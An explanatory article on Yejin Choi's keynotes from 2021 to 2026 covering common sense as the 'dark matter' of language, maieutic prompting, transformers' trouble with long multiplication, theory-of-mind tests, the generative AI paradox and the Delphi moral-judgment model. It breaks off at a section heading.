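# Yejin Choi's keynotes, from "2082: An ACL Odyssey" to pluralistic alignment

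## The 2022 ACL keynote and its three analogies with physics

Yejin Choi is a professor of computer science at Stanford University who works on natural language processing, the computational study of human language. Much of her work concerns common sense, the everyday knowledge of how people and things behave that speakers rely on but seldom state. Before Stanford she taught at the University of Washington and led Mosaic, a project on common sense at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. The MacArthur Foundation made her a fellow in 2022, and the Vector Institute, a research centre in Toronto, also lists a post at the chip maker NVIDIA. In her keynotes from 2021 to 2026, Choi has argued that language depends on unspoken knowledge, that language models have limits which making them larger may not remove alone, that AI should serve people who disagree about values, and that better algorithms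 could make AI available to many more people.

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. It assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. By repeatedly picking a word and adding it to the text, it can answer a question or carry out a task. Nearly all large language models are transformers, a network design from 2017 that represents each word using the words around it, with weights computed anew for each passage. Scaling means improving these models by adding parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), training data and computing power. Scaling laws describe the regular patterns researchers have measured in how much this helps. GPT-3, the OpenAI model used in much of the research in this section, has 175 billion parameters.

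A model that predicts text well may still give useless or harmful answers. Alignment means making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values, commonly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers from the model, a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and further training pushes the model toward answers that the second network scores highly. RLHF turns many people's judgments into one score, which is awkward when they disagree. Disagreement was one of Choi's subjects in 2022.

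Choi's own list of talks has more than a hundred entries since 2020. These are the main ones for her arguments:

| Date | Venue | Title | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | ICLR (machine learning) | Commonsense AI: Myth and Truth | Abstract, slides |
| May 2022 | ACL (computational linguistics) | 2082: An ACL Odyssey: The Dark Matter of Language and Intelligence | Abstract, video, an attendee's account |
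| Sep 2022 | Interspeech (speech technology) | No title on her list | Abstract, video |
| Apr 2023 | TED | Why AI is Incredibly Smart and Shockingly Stupid | Video |
| May 2023 | AAMAS (multi-agent systems) | Common Sense: The Dark Matter of Language and Intelligence | Abstract |
| Jun 2023 | CVPR (computer vision) | 2050: An AI Odyssey: Dark Matter of Intelligence | Abstract, slides |
| Aug 2023 | VLDB (databases) | Common Sense: the Dark Matter of Language and Intelligence | Abstract |
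| May 2024 | MLSys (machine learning systems) | Possible Impossibilities and Impossible Possibilities | Event page |
| Feb 2025 | University of Toronto | The enigma of LLMs: On creativity, pluralism, and paradoxes | Event page |
| Sep 2025 | Carnegie Mellon University | Bending Scaling Laws with Brighter Algorithms | Entry on her list |
| Dec 2025 | NeurIPS (machine learning) | The Art of (Artificial) Reasoning | Entry on her list |
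| Apr 2026 | University of Toronto | Distinguished Lecture, no title on her list | Entry on her list |

### Dublin, May 2022

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) is the main learned society for research on language and computers, and its annual meeting is also called ACL. The sixtieth meeting was held in Dublin in 2022. According to ACL's *Proceedings of the Conference, Vol. 1 (Long Papers)* (2022), it was the first to combine live and remote audiences, after two years online, and it accepted 701 of 3,378 submissions. For the anniversary, the organisers planned a "fire-side chat" on the association's past and its next 60 years. Choi and Barbara Grosz of Harvard, a pioneer of research on dialogue, would each give a talk, and Rada Mihalcea of the University of Michigan would then lead a discussion. Choi's title, "2082: An ACL Odyssey", refers to the year 60 years after the meeting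 and alludes to *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

In her abstract in ACL's *Keynote Speakers*, Choi promised to be "purposefully imaginative and accidentally controversial". She speculated about where the field should go, using published papers as evidence. The society's archive has a video of the session, titled *Fire-side Chat with Barbara Grosz and Yejin Choi* (2022). The fullest written account is in *ACL 2022 Highlights* by Sebastian Ruder, who worked at Google and gave an invited talk at the same meeting. According to Ruder, Choi built the talk on three comparisons with modern physics.

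### Ambiguity and quantum mechanics

Choi told her audience to expect more ambiguity as they came to understand language better, as physicists had found with quantum mechanics. The theory took away some of the definite answers that older physics had given. Light behaves as a wave in some experiments and as a stream of particles in others. In Schrödinger's thought experiment, a cat in a closed box counts as both alive and dead until somebody looks.

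Researchers in her field had mostly done the opposite. To build a dataset, they pay several people to label each example, then check how often the labels agree. Ruder recalls pressure to avoid tasks with low agreement. Researchers also dropped individual examples. SNLI, a well-known collection of sentence pairs, excludes from its development set every pair on which no label wins a majority. In sentiment analysis, where the task is to tell praise from complaint, researchers often threw away the neutral class. But two competent English speakers can read "The food was fine" differently, one as mild approval and the other as a polite complaint. Leaving out such sentences makes a dataset tidier, but a model trained on it gets no examples of remarks that are a bit of both.

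Choi had two papers to support her. The first, *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), by Maarten Sap and colleagues, concerns toxic language. In two online studies the researchers asked people of varied backgrounds and politics to rate posts, and also measured the raters' own beliefs. More conservative raters, and those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. So the disagreement had a pattern, and a majority vote over such labels takes one group's side without anyone having decided to. Choi described the same thing from her own experience to Crosscut (2022) later that year: where she sees a clear microaggression, some people see only free speech. (What an AI system should do about such conflicts of value became the subject of her later work on pluralistic alignment.)

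Her second paper is about training, and it supports her less directly than it seems to. In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) trained a language model called RoBERTa-large on labelled data. After every pass through the data, they recorded the probability the model gave to each example's correct label. The mean of this probability over all passes is the example's "confidence", and its standard deviation is the "variability". They call examples with high variability ambiguous. They then trained a fresh model on only the most ambiguous third of WinoGrande, a set of some 40,000 fill-in-the-blank sentences that call for common sense. It scored 87.6 percent on a separate, older test, against 86.0 for a model trained on all the data and 85.6 for one trained on a random third. On WinoGrande's own validation questions, it scored 78.7, against 79.7 for the model trained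 on all the data. With only the most ambiguous 17 percent or less, training failed and the model scored no better than chance, until they replaced a tenth of those examples with easy ones.

The word "ambiguous" is misleading here because it describes the model. Using SNLI, Swayamdipta and colleagues compared their two measures, confidence and variability, with disagreement between people. They found that people disagree where the model's confidence is low, and that variability adds little once confidence is known. One of their WinoGrande sentences is ambiguous to people. In it, Aaron can hit the snooze button in the mornings but Samuel can't, and the reader must say which of them has to be at work at 10 am. The answer depends on whether the reader thinks 10 am is late. The official answer is Aaron, but the researchers thought Samuel was equally plausible, and the sentence is among the low-confidence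 examples.

The low-confidence examples also helped on WinoGrande, where a model trained on them scored 87.2 on the outside test. On SNLI, the source of the measurements of human disagreement, a model trained on the low-confidence third scored 62.0 on an outside test, compared with 61.8 for the full data and 63.5 for the third on which the model wavered. The low-confidence group also contains many plain labelling errors, so the benefit of keeping human disagreement is hard to isolate. These results are a good reason not to train on easy examples alone. The case for keeping sentences on which people disagree rests more on the work of Sap and colleagues, and on the idea that the disagreement is part of what the sentences mean.

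### The continuum and spacetime

Choi's second claim was that language, knowledge and reasoning form a continuum, although researchers study them as separate areas. The analogy is with relativity, which joined space and time into one spacetime after physicists had treated them as separate. She had made part of this claim a year before in her ICLR abstract, *Commonsense AI*, which lists a continuum between knowledge and reasoning among the truths about common sense.

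Choi (2022) argues the point at more length in *The Curious Case of Commonsense Intelligence*, an essay published in the journal *Daedalus* the same spring as the Dublin talk. Her example is the sentence "Gary stacks kindling and logs and drops some matches." Any reader sees at once that Gary wants to start a fire. The reader draws on stored knowledge of what people do with kindling, but Choi says that this knowledge itself builds up from frequent inferences about what people intend, so it is hard to separate memory from reasoning. Her evidence is COMET, a language model that her group trained further on ATOMIC, a collection of more than 1.3 million commonsense facts and rules in plain English. ATOMIC has nothing about stacking kindling, yet COMET gives Gary's motive as "to start a fire". The example answered a challenge from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of language models,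 but it is a single success, and a reader may fairly ask for more evidence.

In Dublin, Choi used a newer example, *Maieutic Prompting* (Jung, Welleck and colleagues, 2022), a paper from her group that came out the same month. The paper starts from the finding that GPT-3 answered "true" both when asked whether one comes before zero and when asked whether one comes after zero. A single answer from such a model is a poor guide to what the model contains. The paper's method is named after Socrates' way of questioning people until their contradictions come out. It works by prompting, which means giving a model some text, usually with a few solved examples, and reading what it writes next, without changing the model's parameters.

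The procedure first makes the model generate explanations for why a statement would be true and why it would be false. For "War cannot have a tie", the model completes both "True, because" and "False, because". Its explanation for "true" was that a war always has a winner and a loser.

Each explanation then goes back to the model as a question, once as written and once negated ("It is wrong to say that ..."). If the model accepts one version and rejects the other, the explanation passes. If it accepts or rejects both, the explanation becomes a new statement, and the model generates arguments for and against it. The result is a tree of sentences, at most two levels deep in the main experiments. The procedure removes any branch that does not end in an explanation that passed.

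What remains has to become a verdict. Asked whether Captain Kirk is part of *Star Wars*, the model wrote that he is not, because he is a character in *Star Trek*. Jung and colleagues read two things into such an answer, a belief about Kirk and a belief that this fact counts against the original statement, and they turn each into a constraint with a weight. For an explanation E, the weight of the belief is

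w = [p(true | E) − p(true | not E)] / [p(true | E) + p(true | not E)]

so that if the model gives E a probability of 0.9 and its negation 0.1, the weight is 0.8. The link between E and the original statement becomes a rule such as "if E, then the statement is false". In the main version a small second model supplies these rules, each with weight 1, by judging whether one sentence implies or contradicts another.

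A standard logic program, a weighted MAX-SAT solver, then searches for the set of true and false labels that satisfies the most total weight. Suppose the model's case against the war statement is that some wars end in stalemate, and that this belief has weight 0.8. Labeling the original statement true would mean giving up either the belief, which loses 0.8, or the rule, which loses 1. Labeling it false loses no weight, so the solver does that.

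The researchers tested this with GPT-3 on three sets of true-or-false questions, where guessing gets about half right. "Self-consistency" in the table is an alternative method that samples 20 explanations and takes a majority vote.

| Accuracy on development questions (%) | Plain prompting | Self-consistency | Maieutic prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Com2Sense | 58.1 | 61.4 | 72.5 |
| CSQA 2.0 | 54.1 | 60.8 | 69.5 |
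| CREAK | 60.3 | 70.5 | 85.2 |

The maieutic tree holds at most 18 explanations, fewer than the rival method uses, so the gain does not come from having more explanations. Much of it came from the tree's depth. On Com2Sense, a tree with one level reached 61.3 percent and a tree with two levels reached 72.5 percent, while a third level added nothing. The method can only judge whether statements are true or false, and it treats each question separately.

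The results give mixed support for a continuum. GPT-3 plainly had knowledge that one direct question failed to bring out but further questions did, which fits Choi's view that what a model knows depends on how it reasons its way there. But when the researchers removed the second model, which had learned about implication from labelled examples, accuracy on Com2Sense fell to 65.6 percent, losing about half of the gain over plain prompting. A logic solver also makes the final decision. One could therefore draw a fairly clean line through this system, with knowledge in the language model and a good part of the reasoning outside it.

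### Unspoken knowledge and dark matter

The third comparison gave the talk its subtitle. Astronomers believe dark matter exists because visible matter moves as if something else were pulling on it. Choi's "dark matter of language" is the set of unspoken rules about how the world works, which shape how people use and interpret words. In a blog post on the metaphor, Nerlich (2023) quotes her explanation that ordinary matter makes up 5 percent of the universe and that without the invisible rest, "the normal matter doesn't make sense". Choi says common sense is like that too, and is "so obvious that we often don't talk about it".

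Her best example, the phrase "cheeseburger stabbing", comes from the slides of her ICLR keynote a year earlier. Grammatically, it could mean that someone stabbed a cheeseburger, that a cheeseburger stabbed someone or another cheeseburger, or that one person stabbed another in a quarrel over a cheeseburger. Readers settle on the quarrel because they know, without the phrase stating it, that a cheeseburger is useless as a weapon and that stabbing a person is a serious wrong, the kind of thing that gets reported. On Choi's slide, the interpretation from GPT-3 was that a cheeseburger had been stabbed.

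The comparison with dark matter has limits. The 95 percent figure describes the universe, and nobody has measured what share of meaning goes unspoken. Common sense is also easier to study than dark matter because people can be asked to write it down, which is how ATOMIC began, though Choi replies in the *Daedalus* essay that 1.3 million entries are still far too few. The comparison is relevant to AI because language models learn from what people write, and people write down what is unusual and leave out what everyone knows. Eduard Hovy, of Carnegie Mellon and Melbourne, likewise said at another session in Dublin that models fail to learn knowledge that is rare or missing in their data. Yet text may convey much of this knowledge indirectly. A model trained on thousands of crime reports might work out that burgers don't stab people without ever reading a sentence that says so, and COMET's success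 with the kindling is a small example of such learning. Experiments are needed to find out how much models can learn this way.

Choi included values and objectives among the tacit rules that models should learn. She also presented the dark matter analogy to computer vision researchers at CVPR in 2023.

### Formalisms after deep learning

In her Dublin abstract, Choi also argued for "the renewed importance of formalisms, algorithms, and structural inferences". She was arguing against the idea that larger networks would solve the remaining problems. In her ICLR slides, she had compared relying on scale to trying to reach the moon by adding floors to the world's tallest building.

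The call seems at odds with the *Daedalus* essay, in which Choi spends several pages explaining why formal logic failed as a model of human reasoning. In logic, conclusions must be true if the premises are, whereas people in everyday life infer the likeliest story and drop it when they learn something new. Choi illustrates this with a drawing by the psychologist Roger Shepard of two monsters in a tunnel. Viewers see a furious pursuer and a frightened victim, though the two faces are identical, and they would revise the whole story if they learned that the monsters were practising a dance. Philosophers call this kind of inference abduction, or reasoning to the best explanation, and it produces ideas that were not in the premises.

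Her more serious objection is about scale. A logical system needs someone to supply its concepts and rules in advance, and "there is no such oracle". Hand-written rules repeatedly proved too narrow and brittle. Adding probabilities does not help, because it adds no new concepts. She concludes that machines should store commonsense knowledge in ordinary sentences and generate inferences word by word, as GPT-3 generates text.

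Maieutic prompting shows how both positions can stand. It applies logic to sentences that the language model generates for each question, so no one has to write the concepts and rules beforehand. The model serves as the missing oracle, and the solver is there because the model is unreliable. Choi gave up logic as the language for storing knowledge but kept it as a way to check what a model writes. The essay also describes DeLorean, another algorithm that leaves the model itself unchanged. It lets a network that writes from left to right take account of a story's ending when it fills in the middle.

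Other researchers in Dublin wanted similar things. Ruder named structure and modularity as the main themes of a session in which senior researchers presented their next big ideas. Heng Ji of the University of Illinois called for more structure in language models, and Hang Li of ByteDance proposed combining a pre-trained model with a separate part for logical reasoning. Choi later also concluded from the argument that small models with good algorithms could compete with large ones.

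### Grosz's questions and the reception

Grosz's subject for the session was the field's past. In her abstract, she called the previous decade's progress astonishing but said that fluent, human-level conversation outside narrow topics was still out of reach. She thought earlier research on dialogue held lessons for achieving it, if researchers could find a way to build them into deep-learning models. She also warned that these models already raised some of the most serious ethical problems in computing, and that making them better at conversation would raise more. She planned to question Choi about these issues.

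Grosz's warning about ethics has held up better than her point about dialogue. Six months after the Dublin conference, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which could converse fluently on almost any topic, mainly because of scale and human feedback. It drew little on the theories of dialogue that Grosz had in mind.

Ruder found Choi's keynote "inspiring" and said it was the first talk he had seen with slides illustrated by DALL-E 2, OpenAI's new image generator. This is one favorable account, and he mentions no objections from the audience. Choi ended with her own career, which she attributed to luck, an inclusive workplace, humility and taking risks. This fits the belief in her abstract that talent is "made, not born" and that this matters for diversity and equity.

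The question of what older research is still useful for came up again at the ACL meeting in July 2026. Language Log's *Phil Resnik's ACL keynote* (2026) reports that Resnik said the commercial success of language models had become a "success catastrophe" for computational linguistics. His first request to colleagues was to keep using earlier generations' findings while adopting the new methods.

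## The limits of language models: multiplication, false beliefs and three paradoxes

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and a team at Microsoft soon wrote that it showed "sparks" of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Choi gave her keynote "2050: An AI Odyssey" at CVPR that June. In Dublin she had mostly argued that models lack knowledge people never write down. Now she asked whether the transformer itself has limits that more text and computing power would not remove. In her abstract she promised to be "inevitably controversial", whereas a year earlier she had written "accidentally".

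Choi began *2050* by imagining that year's conference, with ChatGPT both writing and reviewing the papers. She contrasted the forecast that AGI was five to ten years away with the reply that nobody had solved compositionality, the ability to solve a problem by correctly combining the solutions of its parts. She also recalled Philipp von Jolly, who told the young Max Planck around 1878 that physics had only a few unimportant holes left to fill. Planck went on to help found quantum physics. Choi then asked whether AGI could arrive without a body, whether RLHF could make models fully factual, and whether transformers could truly master compositionality. Most of her data concerned the last question.

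### Long multiplication as a graph

The data came from a paper Choi wrote with Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), *Faith and Fate*. They chose tasks with a known procedure and one right answer: multiplication, logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and picking numbers from a list to get the highest sum without taking two neighbours. They drew each solution as a computation graph, where every node is a value and arrows connect it to the values calculated from it. For 49 × 7, the graph runs like this:

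1. Multiply 9 by 7 to get 63.
2. Split 63 into a 3, which is the last digit of the answer, and a 6 to carry.
3. Multiply 4 by 7 to get 28.
4. Add the carried 6 to get 34.
5. Join 34 and 3 to get 343.

The depth of a graph is the length of its longest chain of dependent steps. Choi gave a depth of 3 for 9 × 7 and 5 for 49 × 7. Longer numbers make the graph wider as well as deeper, because the solver has to keep more partial results at once.

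Her example on the slides was 999 × 867, which is 866,133. GPT-4 answered 824,133 and, when told to think step by step, 866,733. In the next test, the prompt included five worked examples with every multiplication and carry written out.

| GPT-4's accuracy (%) | 3 by 3 digits | 4 by 4 digits | 5 by 5 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 59 | 4 | 0 |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 92 | 4 | 2 |

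The worked examples were all 3 by 3, so the other two columns show whether GPT-4 could extend the method to longer numbers. The result depends heavily on the prompt. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) used a different prompt with five worked examples and got 77 percent on 4 by 4 products and 44 percent on 5 by 5. Accuracy still fell to 3 percent at 7 by 7 and zero at 9 by 9, but the collapse came at longer numbers than Choi's slides suggest.

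Dziri and colleagues tested whether more training would help by fine-tuning GPT-3, which means training a finished model further on one task. After 1.8 million questions and answers, it got 55 percent of 3 by 3 products right, although its training had included that size. They also tested whether the errors came from the way models cut text into chunks, which can split a number in odd places. They trained a smaller model, GPT-2-XL, from scratch on 90 million examples with every digit as its own chunk, and it got only 10 percent of 3 by 3 products right.

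Finally, they fine-tuned GPT-3 on fully worked solutions for sizes up to 3 by 2. It scored 96 percent on those sizes and close to zero on anything larger. Choi estimated that extending the training data to cover 5 by 5 products would cost about $700 million. Networks sometimes improve suddenly when training continues long after progress has stopped, which is called grokking. Dziri and colleagues spent $90,000 on two long training runs to look for grokking and did not find it.

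### Familiar pieces and compounding errors

Dziri and colleagues proposed two causes. One is that the models recognise pieces of calculations from their training data and join them up, without having a general procedure. To test this, the researchers counted how often the whole calculation behind each value in a model's working, called a subgraph, occurred in the training data. The counts were higher for problems the model got right. They also looked at 4 by 2 products, a size missing from the training data, and found at least one mistake in the working behind 82.3 percent of the correct answers, which suggests that the model got those answers some other way.

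Shortcuts would also explain why wrong answers are often partly right. The last digits of a product depend only on the last digits of the two numbers, and the first digit depends mostly on their first digits. GPT-4's 824,133 has the correct first digit and last three digits. Still, the evidence for matching is a correlation, and a model that had learned the general rule imperfectly might also do best on the calculations most common in its training data. The researchers could not inspect GPT-3's internal workings to tell which explanation was right.

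The other proposed cause is that errors compound. If a task has n independent steps and each goes wrong with probability ε, the chance of getting them all right is (1 − ε)ⁿ. At 99 percent accuracy per step, 100 steps succeed about 37 percent of the time and 500 steps less than 1 percent. For a chain in which each step uses the previous result, Dziri and colleagues added a probability c that a wrong value becomes right again by luck. They proved that the chance of a correct result then sinks, as the chain grows, to at most

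c / (c + ε)

They assumed that c is much smaller than ε, because a wrong input seldom gives the right output. Under that assumption, long chains almost always fail.

The proofs are sound, but real models need not meet their assumptions. Errors may not be independent. A model that misunderstands one rule will fail on the problems that use it but can get the rest right, however long they are. The error rate can also fall. At 1 percent per step, a model has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake, and at 0.01 percent, about 6,900. Most importantly, a model that rereads its work can correct mistakes deliberately. If it errs on 1 percent of steps but has a 9 percent chance at each step of repairing an earlier error, the formula caps its accuracy at 90 percent. The researchers note that their results apply to any capable solver, which would include a person working with a pencil,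 and people can check their sums or use a calculator.

Choi anticipated the suggestion that a model should call a tool such as a calculator for multiplication, and replied, "That's exactly the point!" She then asked whether transformers were the right models for the parts of language and common sense that also require composition but for which no calculator exists. The paper recommends adding planning modules and methods for revising a first answer, so its criticism was of the transformer working alone.

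### Teaching a transformer to multiply

Within a year, Choi had helped refute the strongest reading of her own argument, that transformers cannot learn long multiplication. Deng and colleagues first trained a model on complete worked solutions. They then removed the working a few symbols at a time, starting from the beginning, and kept training until only the question and answer remained. GPT-2 Small, which has less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, reached 99 percent accuracy on 9-by-9-digit multiplication without writing out any steps. With ordinary training, the same model reached 29 percent on 4-by-4 and 1 percent on 5-by-5.

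The network has room for the calculation, but ordinary training fails to find it. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) examines why. After ordinary training, transformers with two and twelve layers both scored under 1 percent on products of two 4-digit numbers. They learned the digits at either end of the answer but got stuck on the middle ones, which depend on many pairs of digits at once. A two-layer model trained by Deng's method got everything right. Its first layer stored products of digit pairs, and its second collected the ones needed for each digit of the answer. Adding just one task to ordinary training, predicting the running sum at each digit, raised accuracy to 99 percent. Bai and colleagues blame the usual training recipe. Size does help somewhat, and a 2-billion-parameter model cited by Deng and colleagues got 90 percent on products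 of two 5-digit numbers without writing out any steps.

All of these successes are at sizes the models trained on. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, tested longer numbers. Wei laid out the product of every pair of binary digits on a grid and trained a network of 321 parameters to update each cell from its neighbours. The network trained on numbers of 2 to 6 binary digits and then multiplied numbers of 4,096 digits without an error in the test. Transformers given the same grid failed beyond the training sizes. The comparison favours Wei's network, because laying out the grid already completes part of the multiplication and the transformers were very small. But they failed in the same way that Dziri and colleagues saw GPT-3 fail.

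Large models have improved since GPT-4. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave the large model Qwen3.5-397B ten solved examples and didn't let it write out its reasoning. It got 90.6 percent of products of two four-digit numbers right, where GPT-4 had managed 4 percent. Still without written reasoning, it scored close to zero on problems with five to seven nested arithmetic operations. Small models do about as badly as GPT-4 did, or worse. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five of them nearly 17,000 products of up to 3 by 4 digits, with no room for working, and the best got 61 percent right. One of the five, Qwen3.5-2B, gave wrong answers that were off by only 1.1 percent on average, and when it got the tens digit wrong, its answer was still correctly odd or even 93 percent of the time.

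Companies now train reasoning models to write out and review long working before they answer. This helps, but it doesn't make them reliable on unfamiliar problems. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) includes a test of multiplication in base 7, where the number after 6 is written 10. On six-digit problems, a reasoning model called R1-14B got 14 percent right on its first attempt. It solved 84 percent at least once in 32 attempts, but repeated attempts are useful only if there is a way to pick out the right one.

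### Seventeen million lines

In mathematics, a computer can check a proof line by line if it is written in the programming language Lean. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the proof has about 17 million lines of code, and two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day. Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

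Under the formula for independent errors, a writer who made one mistake per million lines would have about one chance in 24 million of producing such a proof. The formula doesn't apply because a checker like Lean rejects a faulty step and the model can then try again, so what Dziri and colleagues call c is no longer small.

This refutes the broad prediction that systems built on transformers must fail as reasoning gets longer. The scores on Choi's slides were true of GPT-3 and GPT-4 but are now out of date. A transformer still fails at calculations with enough steps if it has to answer at once, without writing out its working or using tools, and ordinary training on short multiplications is still a poor way to teach it long ones.

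### The moved apples

Choi's other test was of theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think, and it used the kind of story psychologists use. Alice and Bob see apples on the kitchen table. Alice leaves, and Bob moves the apples to the cabinet. The question is where Bob would think that Alice will look for them. The correct answer is the table, because Bob knows that Alice doesn't know about the move. GPT-3's answer in 2022 was the cabinet, and GPT-4's answer in 2023 was the table.

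It would be easy to conclude that GPT-4 had acquired the ability. Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*, another paper with Choi among its authors, changed the stories to find out. On standard stories in which a character has a false belief, GPT-4 was right 73 percent of the time about what that character thinks and 64 percent about what one character thinks another thinks. Choi's slide has a single figure, 68 percent, close to the average. The variants gave these results:

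| Variant of the story | GPT-4's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Two stories joined together, in two rooms | 58 |
| Three characters and three containers | 62 |
| Two characters, one object moved among four containers | 97 |

The 97 percent is slightly inflated, because that variant also includes the simpler kind of question and the other two don't. A result in the paper's appendix is more informative. When the absent character had in fact seen the object move, GPT-4 was only 36 percent accurate on questions about what one character thinks another thinks. A model that had learned to answer "where it was before" would do badly on those questions.

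The researchers addressed this with a program called SymbolicToM, which keeps a separate record of what each character believes and what each thinks the others believe. When something happens in the story, the program updates only the records of the characters who witnessed it. To answer the question about Bob and Alice, it picks out the sentences that Bob thinks Alice knows and asks the model only where the apples are. With this help, GPT-4 scored 100 percent on all three variants. Choi had argued in Dublin for this combination of a language model to handle the sentences and a formal structure to handle the logic.

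The tests had faults too. In one of the standard stories, Ethan leaves the front yard for the kitchen, then Oliver moves an object to another container. When the object was a hat and the container a box, 80 percent of people gave the official answer about where Ethan thinks the object is. With an apple and a pantry, only 20 percent did, because people expect a pantry to be in the kitchen, where Ethan would see the apple. The researchers added sentences to make the locations clear. GPT-4's scores are from May 2023 and don't show how 2026 models perform, but the case for testing variants applies to any model that passes the familiar story.

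### Common sense, Moravec and generation

In the last part of the keynote, Choi tried to describe how the same model could pass the bar exam and fail at things a child can do. Her "commonsense paradox" consists of four statements that she thinks are all true: common sense is trivial for humans and hard for machines; among humans, as Voltaire put it, common sense is not so common; language models acquire a vast amount of it; and in some ways, as the AI researcher Yann LeCun says, AI is worse than a dog.

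These are less contradictory than they look, since a model can have knowledge and fail to use it, as GPT-3 did in the experiments with maieutic prompting. In her TED talk that April, Choi gave the example of asking GPT-4 how long thirty pieces of clothing take to dry in the sun if five take five hours. GPT-4 said thirty hours. It surely had plenty of text about laundry to learn from, but the question is worded like a multiplication problem. A company can correct such an answer once it becomes known, and Choi asked at CVPR whether RLHF was becoming a game of whack-a-mole.

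Moravec's paradox is an older observation, made by the roboticist Hans Moravec and others, that it is comparatively easy to make computers play checkers or do well on intelligence tests, and very hard to make them see and move like a one-year-old. Choi asked her audience of vision researchers whether language might be the easier problem. Her explanation was that language models had both a huge supply of training data and a simple task to learn from it, while vision and robotics did not yet have anything as powerful. The AI proofs of 2026 fit Moravec's ordering, because machines can now do some of the hardest adult reasoning. They fit his explanation less well, because he thought reasoning needed little computation, and the models that now do it need enormous amounts.

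Choi's third paradox was new, and her slide still marked it with a question mark. People generally find understanding easier than producing, so more of them can follow a good novel than write one. For AI, the reverse seemed to be true. That November, *The Generative AI Paradox* (West et al., 2023) turned the idea into a hypothesis: if a person and a model are equally good at producing answers to a task, the person should be clearly better at understanding such answers.

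The researchers measured understanding in two ways. In the selective test, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and people had to choose the right answer from several candidates, on 13 sets of language tasks such as dialogue and summarising. On 10 of the 13 sets, at least one model beat humans at producing answers but lost to them at choosing, and on 7 both models did. The models did much worse when the wrong answers were harder to rule out. When GPT-4 had to pick the right summary of a news article, it scored 100 percent if the alternatives were off the subject and 19 percent if they were subtly wrong, while people stayed accurate.

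In the interrogative test, the model answered questions about its own text. GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spend years sketching designs for a house, then answered that they had sketched only one. West and colleagues suggest that training rewards a model for reproducing expert text, and rewards understanding only as far as it helps the model reproduce that text.

The evidence is better for the selective test than for the test that questioned models about their own output, because the researchers didn't have people write stories and then answer questions about them. They assumed that people could answer simple questions about their own work. The picture experiments are even weaker evidence about a single system, because Midjourney drew the images and different systems judged them. Other 2023 studies cited in the paper found that language models can spot mistakes in their own output,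 an ability that reasoning models now depend on.

The Riemann proof resembles the paradox, but a proof that is hard to explain is different from a model that can't answer simple questions about its own story. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Not all AI proofs are so opaque. Human experts had managed to unpack an AI proof of a related result a month earlier, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

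## From machine morality to pluralistic alignment

Choi counted values among the unspoken rules that machines should learn, and her group had already tried to teach values to a model before the Dublin keynote. In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI put that model, Delphi, online, where it gave short moral verdicts on everyday acts that visitors typed in. It rated killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang et al., 2021) describes how Delphi was built.

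### Delphi's textbook

The training data, which the researchers call a moral textbook, has 1.7 million entries. Many of the situations come from the advice column Dear Abby and from Reddit forums, including one where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. Paid online workers had supplied the judgments for earlier datasets. The collection is smaller than the total suggests, because about 1.45 million entries come from one dataset with 292,000 rules of thumb, such as that running the blender at 5 am is rude. The researchers multiplied these by adding context, turning statements into questions, and reversing rules so that the model would learn to reject the reversed version. They then trained an 11-billion-parameter network that was already trained on commonsense questions.

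Delphi gave acceptable answers to 92.8 percent of 1,000 unseen examples. GPT-3 scored 60.2 percent, or 82.8 percent with solved examples in its prompt. The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), adds GPT-4, which scored 79.5 percent without examples. An answer counted as acceptable if most of three crowdworkers found it plausible, so the score measures how well Delphi matches the opinions of people like those who taught it, who were mostly educated white Americans. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, who surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models, object to this kind of test in general because matching people's verdicts on carefully chosen cases may not show that a model has the moral reasoning it needs in real use.

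Delphi often made mistakes that no person would make. It classified drum practice as okay at 12:00 and 12:15 but rude at 12:30, and genocide as acceptable "if it creates jobs". According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors to the website soon found that they could easily get racist and sexist verdicts, and the site had a disclaimer within days.

To measure the bias, Jiang and colleagues paired 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people. Delphi failed to affirm a right in 1.3 percent of cases, and in 6.1 percent where wealth or class defined the group. The overall figure fell to 0.2 percent when the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", so some of the apparent bias was a description of how the world treats poor people. The researchers also retrained Delphi on 78,000 of the visitors' questions with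 corrected answers, which halved the error rate on the original wording.

### The weight of an ox

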